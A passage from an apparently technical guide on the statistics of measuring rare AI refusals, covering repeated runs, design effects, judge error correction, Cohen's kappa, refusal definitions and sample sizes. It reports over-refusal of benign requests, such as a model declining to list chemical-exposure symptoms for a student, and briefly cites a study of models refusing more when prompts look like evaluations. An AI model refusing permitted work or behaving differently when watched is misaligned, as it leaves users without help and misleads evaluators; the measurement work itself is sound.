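Miller's split of the variance into two parts extends to repeated runs. If x is again the model's probability of refusing a particular prompt, then with n prompts and m runs of each, the variance of the observed rate is

Var(p̂) = Var(x)/n + E[x(1 − x)]/(nm)

The first term comes from the choice of prompts and the second from chance in the responses. Running each prompt more times increases m, which shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Running each prompt twice instead of once then cuts the variance by a third, but unlimited runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds.

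A paraphrase changes a prompt's wording but keeps its topic. Running several paraphrases therefore averages out the effects of wording and of chance in the responses, but not the effect of which topics the evaluator chose. Translations likewise average out the effect of language.

The size of these effects varies from test to test. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to dodge a claim with a rhetorical fallacy, such as attacking the person who made it. It put 80 claims into 15 prompt templates and ran each combination five times at temperature 1. Refusal rates depended much more on the template than on the claim. The average rate for each claim was between 19% and 30%, but GPT-5.5 never refused when the prompt asked for a debate coach's teaching examples and always refused when the prompt named a fallacy and mentioned a political campaign.

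Kanke's 95% interval for GPT-5.5's overall refusal rate, 52.3% to 53.3%, comes from a bootstrap that resamples the claims and keeps the templates fixed. Treating the 15 templates as a random sample instead would give a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The narrow interval therefore applies to new claims in the same templates and is little help in estimating the refusal rate for new templates.

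### The design effect

How much repetition helps depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts:

ρ = Var(x)/(p(1 − p))

It is also the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. If ρ is 1, the model either always or never refuses a given prompt, so a second run adds nothing. If ρ is 0, the model is equally likely to refuse every prompt, so a second run is as good as a new prompt. Substituting ρ into the variance formula gives

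Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The fraction is the variance for nm independent prompts. The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates that variance. Dividing nm by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give the same variance.

For 100 prompts, ten runs of each and ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 and the effective sample size is 1,000/8.2, or 122. The Wilson upper limit for 0 refusals in 122 is 3.1%, so the 900 extra responses lower the limit only from 3.7% to 3.1%. More runs would barely lower it further, because the effective sample size can't exceed n/ρ, which is 125 here. The table gives effective sample sizes for 100 prompts at other values of ρ.

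| ρ | 5 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs | Unlimited runs | Upper limit for 0 refusals in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 | no limit | 0.38% |
| 0.1 | 357 | 526 | 917 | 1,000 | 0.72% |
| 0.5 | 167 | 182 | 198 | 200 | 2.07% |
| 0.8 | 119 | 122 | 125 | 125 | 3.05% |
| 0.95 | 104 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 3.54% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3.70% |

Most measured values of ρ are high. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports 0.59 to 0.95 for different models on a coding benchmark. In Kanke's data, GPT-5.5 refused 48.4% of the combinations of claim and template in all five runs and 44.1% in none, which gives a ρ of about 0.93. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, has 225 short scenarios, each run 30 times, for a total of 6,750 runs. At temperature 0 the answers hardly varied, so treating the runs as independent would have made the standard errors too small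 by a factor of about 5.5, or √30, which is the factor expected when ρ is 1.

Repeated labels from a judge have the same problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

The design effect is a formula for variances, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only a first approximation. It suggests a beta-binomial model as a more principled method. This assumes that x follows a beta distribution across prompts and gives the chance of zero refusals directly. With ρ = 0.8, the beta-binomial model lowers the upper limit in the example to about 2.3%. The limit is highest, at about 2.9%, if the AI model refuses a few prompts about 80% of the time and never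 refuses the others. The approximation therefore slightly overstates the upper limit in this example.

### Translations

In Miller's analysis of MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics questions in ten languages, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the one that treats all 2,500 versions as independent questions. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, so the set carried as much information as roughly 700 independent questions. Translating a refusal test could add more or less information than this, because ρ for refusals may differ from ρ for arithmetic. The same uncertainty applies to the seven-language prompt sets in Anthropic's system cards.

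Translations can also reveal differences between languages that are hidden in an average. *HealMed* (2026) counted refusals of medical questions in nine languages, with 400 responses per language. GPT-4o refused in 16 of 3,600 responses overall (0.44%), and 14 of those refusals were in Swahili and Zulu. The other seven languages had two refusals in 2,800 responses. The observed rate in Zulu was 2%, with a Wilson interval of 1.0% to 3.9%.

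None of Gemini-3-Flash's 3,600 responses was a refusal. If all the responses were independent, the upper limit on its average refusal rate would be 0.11%. For a person who uses only Zulu, the relevant limit is 0.95%, the limit for 400 responses, because GPT-4o's results show that a low rate in other languages doesn't guarantee a low rate in Zulu.

### Zero refusals give no estimate of ρ

Evaluators normally estimate ρ by dividing the variance between prompts by the total variance. If none of the responses is a refusal, both variances are zero and the estimate is 0/0.

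The result doesn't rule out a high ρ either. If the true refusal rate is 2% and ρ is 0, the chance of no refusals in 1,000 responses to 100 prompts is about two in a billion. If ρ is 1, the 1,000 responses are equivalent to only 100 independent ones, and the chance is 0.98^100, or 13%. So a clean result is strong evidence against a 2% rate only if the evaluator already knows that ρ is low.

Clustered standard errors, which Miller brought from the social sciences to language model evaluation in 2024, don't solve the problem. They need no separate estimate of ρ, because they measure the correlation from the scores themselves:

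SE² = SE₀² + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, N is the number of responses, s is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the observed rate. The sum covers every pair of different responses in the same cluster, where a cluster might be ten runs of one prompt. The method works well on large tests. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. Software such as *evalci* (2026) computes the clustered standard error automatically.

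When a model refuses nothing, every s and the average s̄ are zero, so the clustered standard error is zero too. If the model refuses one of 100 prompts in all ten runs, the formula gives exactly the Wald standard error for one refusal in 100, and the interval again has a negative lower limit. The cluster bootstrap resamples prompts together with all their responses, so when there are no refusals its interval has zero width, just like the ordinary bootstrap's.

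### Setting a limit without an estimate of ρ

The safest option is to count prompts. An evaluator marks a prompt as refused if the model refused it in any run, then computes the interval from the number of prompts. With no refusals in 100 prompts, the upper limit is 3.7% whatever the value of ρ. This limit also applies to the chance of a refusal in a single run, because that chance can't be larger than the chance of refusing at least once in ten runs.

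Counting prompts rather than responses makes a large difference for small sets. In RefusalBench, for example, seven models refused all 75 times, but they faced only 15 different prompts. The upper limit on harmful compliance is 20% for 15 prompts, compared with 4.9% for 75 independent prompts.

When some responses fail, the share of prompts with any failure can differ from the share of failed responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a system card in which 4 of 328 prompts were flagged after five responses to each. The exact interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The card doesn't give the number of failed responses, which could be from 4 to 20 out of 1,640, or 0.2% to 1.2%. A report needs to include both counts because users receive individual responses.

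Repeated samples can also exaggerate the evidence for a difference between conditions. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests whether models refuse more often when a prompt looks like part of an evaluation. One of its secondary tests uses 98 sets of responses to seven items and gives a p-value of 0.001. The paper notes that this overstates the evidence because it treats the runs as independent. With the seven items as the units, a signed-rank test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.016, which is 2 × (1/2)^7. The paper's main test uses 20 items and gives a p-value of 0.007.

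A second option is to borrow ρ from a comparable model that does refuse some of the prompts, but Kanke's results show how unreliable this can be. GPT-5.5's ρ was 0.93. On the same prompts, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 19 times in 6,000 responses. Each refusal was of a different combination of claim and template, and DeepSeek answered in the other four runs of that combination, so its estimated ρ is about zero. Its 6,000 responses would count in full with its own ρ but as only about 1,270 with GPT-5.5's. Neither figure accounts for the claims and templates that the combinations share. When a model hasn't refused anything, an evaluator can't tell which of these two it resembles, so a limit based on a borrowed ρ is best reported alongside the limit for ρ = 1.

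The third option is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which jointly estimates each prompt's refusal probability and how much those probabilities vary. Bowyer and colleagues give each prompt or cluster its own probability, drawn from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, where θ is the overall rate and d controls how similar the clusters are, with ρ = 1/(1 + d). Their prior is uniform for θ and exponential with a mean of 1 for d, which puts the median of ρ at 0.59.

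In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, intervals from clustered standard errors had too little coverage on small sets, and only the hierarchical model's intervals had the right coverage. But they drew the simulated data from the same priors that the model used, which favours the model, and few of the simulated rates were near zero.

With their priors, no refusals in 100 prompts run ten times each gives a 95% credible interval for the refusal rate that ends at about 2.3%. Raising the prior mean of d from 1 to 10 lowers the median of ρ to 0.13 and the upper end of the interval to about 1.4%, with the same data. Readers therefore need to know the priors for both d and the refusal rate.

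Giving every prompt its own prior can greatly overstate a refusal rate near zero. With a uniform prior for each prompt, ten non-refusals give a posterior mean of 1/12, or 8.3%. Averaging over 100 such prompts gives an interval of roughly 7% to 10% for a model that refused nothing in 1,000 responses. A hierarchical model avoids this by sharing information between prompts, which *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes as partial pooling.

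### How much refusals vary from run to run

A model can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that with a fixed prompt set and no deliberate randomness, only 12% to 58% of responses were identical between runs, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal labels changed. This happens because the server processes requests in batches. A different batch changes the order of some additions, which changes the rounding and can change one word and then everything after it. The label changes nearly cancelled out in that paper's averages, but for a model with no refusals, every change adds one.

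A temperature of zero can also hide rare refusals. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can shift the average score. A model that refuses each of 100 prompts 5% of the time at its normal temperature would probably refuse none of them at temperature zero, where it always outputs the most likely next word.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, measured how many failures a few runs per prompt can miss. Broadwater tested four models, including GPT-4o, on about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark. Failures were harmful responses, incoherent responses and missing refusals. With three samples per prompt at temperature 0, 81.7% of prompt–model pairs had no failures. Broadwater then ran each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

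The deeper sampling exposed intermittent failures, even at temperature 0, on prompts that had looked safe. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate took about 20 to 50 runs to settle. Models with similar scores on the shallow test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. Broadwater doesn't report how many of the 81.7% later failed.

Such failures are easy to miss. A prompt with a 10% failure probability passes all of three runs 73% of the time, but all of 50 runs only 0.5% of the time. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates failure rates. It does underestimate the share of prompts that ever fail, which can only grow with more runs. But if the runs are independent, the estimated average failure rate per response is correct on average with either three runs or 100.

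Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and a judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. The share of prompts whose label changed between seeds was 9.5% at temperature 0 and 19.6% at temperature 1. The most unstable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics.

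Some of this instability may come from the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts received more than one label with one judge and 27% with another.

A single run matched the majority label from all 20 runs 92.4% of the time, and the majority of three runs did so 95.0% of the time. Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt. That is sensible for classifying individual prompts, but it matters less for an overall rate, where errors in both directions partly cancel. If ρ is 0.8, running 292 prompts three times gives about as much information as running 337 independent prompts once. The same number of responses would cover all 876 prompts once.

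### When to run the same prompt again

Repeated runs are the right choice when an evaluator wants to know about a particular prompt, such as how often a model refuses a common customer question or whether it ever answers a dangerous one. The runs are then the sample, and the binomial formulas apply to them directly. Three runs without a refusal give a one-sided upper limit of 63% on that prompt's refusal probability, and it takes about 300 such runs to lower the limit to 1%.

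Someone who sends a harmful prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, even if the model refuses that prompt 99% of the time. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimated a separate refusal probability for each of 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. GPT-4o mini refused most of them more than 95% of the time. But there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time, a weakness that the average rate would hide. The analysis covers only those 100 prompts, not new ones.

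Their method also saves runs by choosing the next prompt according to how much another response should reduce the uncertainty. When the goal was to count the prompts that the model refuses at least 95% of the time, this was no better than running all the prompts equally often, because nearly all of them had refusal rates close to or above 95%. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it needed 54% to 84% fewer responses.

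If a model refuses one of 100 benign prompts, running that prompt ten more times can also show whether the refusal was a chance event, like DeepSeek's, or whether the model nearly always refuses it. A user can respond to a chance refusal by asking again, but has to reword a question that the model nearly always refuses. The evaluator should leave these extra runs out of the overall refusal rate, because they all use a prompt chosen for having been refused.

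## What does an imperfect judge do to a rate near zero?

The intervals so far assume that every label is correct. When true refusals are rare, the errors of a judge that is right 99% of the time can account for most or all of the counted refusals.

A judge's sensitivity is the share of true refusals that it flags, and its specificity is the share of true non-refusals that it leaves unflagged. Suppose a model answers all 500 benign prompts and the judge's specificity is 99%. The judge will flag about five answers by mistake, and the 95% Wilson interval for 5 in 500 runs from 0.4% to 2.3%, which excludes the true rate of zero. Adding prompts makes this worse because the interval narrows around the judge's 1% false alarm rate. With 5,000 prompts, the judge flags about 50 answers and the interval runs from 0.8% to 1.3%.

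If p is the true refusal rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, the share of responses that the judge flags is on average

f = q₁p + (1 − q₀)(1 − p)

The first term is the true refusals the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. For a true rate of 0.2% and a sensitivity of 90%, the judge in the example would correctly flag an average of 0.9 refusals in 500 prompts and wrongly flag an average of five answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) that the raw rate is too high on average below a certain true rate and too low above it. For this judge the crossover is at 9.1%, so on average it overstates every refusal rate near zero.

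### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (f + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The numerator subtracts the expected false-alarm rate from the flagged share, and the denominator corrects for missed refusals. If the judge flags eight of 500 responses, the corrected rate is (0.016 − 0.01)/0.89, or 0.7%. Five flags give exactly zero, and three give −0.4%.

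Negative results are common near zero because the formula subtracts the average number of false alarms, while the actual number varies. If a model refuses nothing, this judge will flag fewer than five of its 500 answers 44% of the time, which makes the corrected rate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. This is reasonable for a single rate, but it would bias an average over many models upwards because it removes low errors and keeps high ones.

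The correction also can't recover refusals when the judge flags nothing, because with f = 0 the numerator is q₀ − 1, which is at most zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the judge flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

When a judge flags five of 500 responses as refusals, the implied true refusal rate is zero if the judge's specificity is 99%, but 1.0% if it is 99.9%. Evaluators have to estimate specificity from responses that people have labelled, and one mistake in 100 labelled non-refusals is compatible with a specificity anywhere from 94.5% to 99.8%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) based one of its specificity estimates on only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with that estimate were negative.

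Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + p² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled non-refusals and refusals. When p is near zero, the factor p² makes the uncertainty about sensitivity negligible, but the uncertainty about specificity counts almost in full. So most of the labelling effort should go into non-refusals. The full formula in Lee and colleagues adds a few imaginary labels, much as Agresti and Coull do for a single rate. For 5 flags in 500, with 198 of 200 non-refusals and 45 of 50 refusals labelled correctly, it gives an interval from 0 to 2.1%. With 2,970 of 3,000 non-refusals correct, the upper limit falls to 1.6%.

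Showing that a very good judge is good enough takes about 3,000 labelled non-refusals. If the judge mistakes none of them for refusals, the evaluator can use the rule of three to put its false alarm rate below 0.1%. If the judge has a false alarm rate of 1%, measuring that rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 labelled non-refusals. Few evaluators will label that many responses to correct a test of 500 prompts.

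Reusing one set of labels for several models saves work, but it assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every model's answers. Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using judges that marked answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for another's, where 1 is no better than guessing. In the worst case, a comparison corrected with shared labels favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

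A judge can mistake an answer for a refusal when the model hedges a lot before answering. If the judge's specificity is 99.8% on model A and 98% on model B, and neither model refuses any of 500 prompts, the judge is expected to count 1 refusal for A and 10 for B. Fisher's test gives those counts a p-value of about 0.01, although the whole difference comes from the judge.

### False alarms in practice

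In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) searched four training corpora of 51,760 responses each for openings that look like refusals. Of the 324 hits, only 57 were real refusals when checked by eye. Half of the other 267 hedged and then answered, and the rest were mostly quoted dialogue, role-play instructions or phrases that belonged to the content.

A similar hand check gave a very different result. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three models how they would feel about social situations such as renting a room to someone with a mental illness. Their filter, which caught stock phrases such as "I can't" and very short replies, matched 67 of 360 responses, and 63 of those were real refusals.

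The second rule raised false alarms ten times as often as the first, even though it looks more accurate. The table includes two other keyword rules that people checked by hand, from *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), on biosecurity risks, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), on bias against users.

| Keyword rule | True refusals in the sample | False alarms among non-refusals | Share of flags that were false |
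|---|---|---|---|
| Rath | 0.03% | 267 in about 207,000 (0.13%) | 82% |
| Kashif and colleagues | 17.5% | 4 in 297 (1.3%) | 6% |
| *Dialect vs Demographics* | 34% | 0 in 333 | 0% |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 47% | 4 in 106 (3.8%) | 7% |

Rath's rule had a specificity of about 99.87%, but most of its flags were wrong because there were hardly any refusals to find. The first two rows count unflagged responses as non-refusals, which barely affects these figures. Two of the three models in Kashif and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 and Mistral, refused nothing, so all of their matches were false alarms.

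*Dialect vs Demographics* treats its result of 0 in 333 as confirmation that the rule never mistakes an answer for a refusal. But that result is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 0.9%, ten times the over-refusal rate Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5. The models in that study also had to reply in a single sentence, which left little room to hedge before answering.

Classifiers and language-model judges usually agree with people more often than keyword rules do. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, two annotators labelled 200 responses from 32 models. A list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones. A language model fine-tuned to detect refusals agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), WildGuard, a trained classifier, matched the human consensus on 96.3% of XSTest responses,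 while phrase matching did so on 90.0%.

These comparisons are a weak guide to near-zero rates because their samples contain so many refusals. The judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) labelled 95 of 100 responses correctly, but people had classed 77 of the 100 as non-compliant. Even if the judge had labelled all of the other 23 correctly, that couldn't rule out a false alarm rate of 12%.

A safety classifier such as LlamaGuard-3 detects harmful responses, and a polite refusal is harmless, so *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) rejects it as a measure of over-refusal. Language-model judges can refuse to judge. When *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to check GPT-4o's labels, some of the judgments failed for safety reasons. The two models agreed on 95.2% of the rest.

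### Read every flag and sample the rest

When the refusal rate is low, a person can read every flagged response and remove the false alarms. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 responses and a person finds that four are real refusals. After the person removes the other 96 from the count, the judge's specificity no longer affects the measured refusal rate.

Missed refusals are much harder to find because they are scattered among 9,900 unflagged responses. If the evaluator reads m of these at random and finds no refusal, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/m on the share that are refusals. With 300 read, the limit is 1%, or 99 missed refusals, far more than the four confirmed. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires reading about 3,000 responses and still allows around ten missed refusals.

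Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026), in *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, used this design to re-examine their own earlier results. They had given benign prompts, mostly with added safety instructions, to eight models that read images and text, and their keyword rule had flagged 7,532 of 28,000 outputs as refusals. They then used a language model to judge nearly all the flagged outputs and a tenth of the unflagged ones, which lowered the estimate to about 138 refusals, or 0.52%. Most of the false flags came from models that repeated words from the safety instructions, such as "harmful" and "unethical", before answering. This is an extreme case, because models would repeat such words less often in ordinary use.

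The audit was much less precise for individual combinations of model and instructions. Each combination had 500 outputs, so its sample of unflagged outputs contained at most about 50, and each refusal in that sample represented ten. The upper limits reached 10.9% for some combinations, even without allowing for the judge's errors. Nutfullin and colleagues separately identified 31 unmistakable refusals, 27 of which contained none of the keywords.

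Testing the judge on known refusals takes less work than searching for the ones it missed. If the judge catches a share q₁ of refusals and a person removes the false alarms, the confirmed rate averages q₁p, where p is the true rate. Dividing the upper limit for the confirmed rate by q₁ therefore gives an upper limit for the true rate. With no confirmed refusals in 500 prompts, the one-sided upper limit is 0.6% for a perfect judge and 1.1% for the phrase list that caught 53 of 94 refusals.

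This works only if the judge catches the refusals under test as often as the known ones. Refusals of harmful prompts are easy to collect, but they may be blunter than refusals of benign prompts. Misses can also cluster on one kind of prompt. In a second test by Kashif and colleagues, Llama 3.1 wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe in 20 refusals, all of them to prompts about North Koreans. A rule that matches only the straight apostrophe would miss all 20 and find 71 refusals instead of 91.

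Because people will read the flagged responses anyway, it makes sense to choose a judge that flags too many. For example, an evaluator can flag a response if either a keyword rule or a language-model judge marks it as a refusal. This adds false alarms, which take time to read, but reduces misses, which are otherwise hard to detect.

### Why Cohen's kappa misleads

Evaluators often justify a judge by reporting Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance:

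κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two labellers would agree if each flagged responses at random at their usual rate. When nearly all labels are "non-refusal", chance agreement is close to 100%, so the formula divides one very small number by another.

A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity has an expected kappa against perfect human labels of 0.89 if half of the responses are refusals, 0.46 if 0.5% are, and 0.15 if 0.1% are. Kappa falls even though the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If a model refuses nothing, kappa is exactly zero when the judge flags any answers, however many, and undefined (0/0) when it flags none.

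When refusals are rare, plain percentage agreement can be high even if a judge's "refusal" labels are unreliable. Nutfullin and colleagues had a judge assess the same outputs twice, which gave 580 pairs of labels. The labels agreed in 95.3% of pairs, but almost all of these were agreed non-refusals. Their figures imply that both labels were "refusal" in three pairs and only one was in 27, so a single "refusal" label from this judge was weak evidence of a refusal.

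A kappa of 0.89 from a balanced sample shows that a judge can recognise clear refusals, but not that its false alarm rate is below 0.1%. Arawjo warns against running statistical tests on raw judge labels, however high the agreement is, and recommends estimating the judge's bias from a small sample with human labels. This correction helps at moderate refusal rates but can often fail near zero. If a judge has a 1% error rate, a random sample of 25 responses has a 78% chance of containing none of its mistakes, in which case the estimated bias is zero and the correction removes none of the false alarms.

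### What counts as a refusal

People who read every response by hand can still disagree about what counts as a refusal. Of the 240 Gemma 3 and Mistral responses that Kashif and colleagues kept, 11 opened with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answered the prompt. Counting these as refusals would raise the two models' combined rate from 0% to 4.6%. The Wilson upper limit for 0 in 240 is 1.6%, so the choice of definition matters more than the sampling error. Kashif and colleagues suggest recording such responses as a third category.

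Other borderline responses need written rules. The judge in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts two kinds of response as refusals: vague deflections, and answers to harmful requests that stay on topic but leave out the usable details. It labels requests for clarification "ambiguous". OR-Bench treats a response that suggests alternatives without answering as an indirect refusal, so a safe redirection would count as a refusal there. A phrase-matching rule would probably not count it as one.

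Empty replies are harder to classify because their cause is often hidden. *GMP* (2026), a content-moderation benchmark, treats them as refusals and reports rates above 90% for GPT-oss 20B. Three of the Qwen models that Nutfullin and colleagues tested also returned empty replies, but stopped when the researchers fixed the prompt format. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes the reverse mistake, in which software reported a refusal as an empty response and asked the model again. An evaluator who kept only the final reply could miss the refusal.

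Sometimes a provider's filter blocks the prompt before the model sees it. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, filters blocked 585 of 600 requests to Claude Fable 5.1, which scored at least 0.91 on the 14 that got through. A block counts as a refusal in a measure of how often the service fails users, but not in a measure of how the model behaves. Filters blocked none of the requests to GPT-6 Astra, but 50 failed in transmission. An evaluator who counted every missing answer as a refusal would report a refusal rate of 8.3% for GPT-6 Astra instead of zero.

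Blocks can also be inconsistent. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) found that the filter for Kimi K3 let a request through twice, then blocked it ten times in a row. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), OpenAI's filter rejected four requests to one model, but all four returned valid answers when the researchers resent them. The study's original rule didn't count these rejections as attempts. A later rule immediately counts any new rejection as a refusal, so it would have added four refusals to the count for the same events.

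How many answers get cut off depends on the length limit the evaluator sets. In one check in the same study, the limit cut off 2 of 21 answers from a Qwen model and all five from a Gemma model. A judge may mistake a cut-off response for a refusal if it stops after an opening paragraph of warnings, or for an answer if it stops before a refusal. Rerunning the prompt with a higher limit usually resolves the case, provided the evaluator does so for every cut-off response and not just those that look like refusals.

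## How can an evaluation be designed to see smaller differences?

Running more prompts always helps. An evaluator can show that a model's refusal rate is below 1% with a few hundred prompts, but needs thousands to show that one model refuses 1% of prompts and another 2%. The sample sizes below come from the binomial model and assume independent prompts and correct labels.

### How many prompts to run

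Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a refusal rate is below 1% and expects to see no refusals. As in the rule of three, a model with a true rate of 1% should have at most a 5% chance of refusing nothing:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.99 = 298.1

That means 299 prompts. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

A plan that requires zero refusals on 299 prompts fails many good models. A model with a true refusal rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of refusing at least one prompt. Allowing one refusal raises the number of prompts needed to 473, but the same model then passes 92% of the time instead of 74%. The evaluator has to choose between the two plans before running either.

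Comparing two models takes more prompts. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference, and evaluators usually aim for 80%. If model A never refuses and model B has a true refusal rate of 1%, B must refuse at least six prompts for the exact tests to detect the difference. With 600 prompts, B would refuse six on average, but it would refuse at least six in only about 55% of evaluations. Raising that to 80% takes about 790 prompts for each model, enough for B to refuse about 7.9 on average.

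When both models sometimes refuse, the true gap has to be 1.96 standard errors to reach significance in half of all evaluations, and another 0.84 to reach it in 80%. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of prompts per model:

n = 2.80² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)]/(pB − pA)²

For true rates of 1% and 2%, this is 7.84 × 0.0295/0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts per model. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative, needs about 2,500. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number towards 790 if model B refuses every prompt that model A refuses.

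| True rates | Prompts per model | Expected refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 1% | 790 | 0 and 8 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 20 and 39 |

In the last three rows, one model refuses twice as often as the other, and detecting this takes roughly 20 refusals from one model and 40 from the other, whatever the rates are. The number of refusals needed to measure a single rate is similarly constant. By McGrath and Burke's planning formula, measuring a rate to within 40% of its own size takes about 2,400 prompts at 1% and 24,000 at 0.1%, which is about 24 refusals in either case. So an evaluator who can't run more prompts needs prompts that produce more refusals.

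### Harder prompts

Old tests of over-refusal produce few refusals from current models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave prompts from ten public test sets to six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and counted a refusal only when two judge models agreed on it. On XSTest, the models refused between one and seven of 250 prompts (0.4% to 2.8%). Even the difference between those extremes has a p-value of about 0.07 in Fisher's test. The hard subset of OR-Bench still distinguishes between the models.

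Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the same problem with the company's own tests and describes an experimental replacement. Anthropic generated 5,000 benign prompts for each of 14 policy areas and rewrote them to add academic framing or elaborate justifications. In one example, a question about how unconscious bias forms is rewritten to first introduce the user as a graduate student writing a thesis.

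| Prompt set | Benign prompts | Refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% to 2.8% (six models, 2026) |
| OR-Bench, full set | 80,000 | 49% for GPT-3.5-turbo-0301, 73% for Claude 2.1 (2023 models) |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | about 1,000 at release, 1,319 in Jordan's screen | 3.0% to 99.8% (2023 and 2024 models) |
| Anthropic, baseline | from a handwritten set of 6,000 | 0.09% to 0.83% (four Claude models, 2026) |
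| Anthropic, higher-difficulty | 70,000 | 0.04% to 8.50% (the same four) |

Anthropic's harder set spread the four models much further apart, but it also reversed their order:

| Model | Baseline, seven languages | Baseline, English only | Higher-difficulty, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.83% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.26% | 0.04% | 6.01% |
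| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09% | 0.04% | 8.50% |

At these rates, about 100 of the harder prompts would be enough to show that Sonnet 4.5 refuses more of them than Opus 4.6 does. It would take roughly 1,700 of the baseline prompts to show that Opus 4.6 refuses more of those.

Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 did better on the harder set because that set is only in English and leaves out explosives, where the model is more cautious. Language can't fully explain this, since Opus 4.6 refused nine times as often as Sonnet 4.5 on the English baseline prompts. The cause of the rise in Sonnet 4.5's rate is clearer. The model tended to treat a long justification as an attempt to look legitimate, and declined to list symptoms of chemical exposure for a user who described a medical school presentation at length. The harder set therefore largely measures how models react to long justifications. That is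 useful to know, but a customer whose users ask short questions would choose the wrong model by relying on it.

The drawback of any hard set is that its refusal rate applies to the hard prompts, not to ordinary use. Cui and colleagues call the full OR-Bench set a better indicator of normal use than the hard subset. Selecting the subset by particular models' refusals may also have changed some rankings. Llama-2-70b refused slightly less than its two smaller versions on the full set but more than both on the hard subset.

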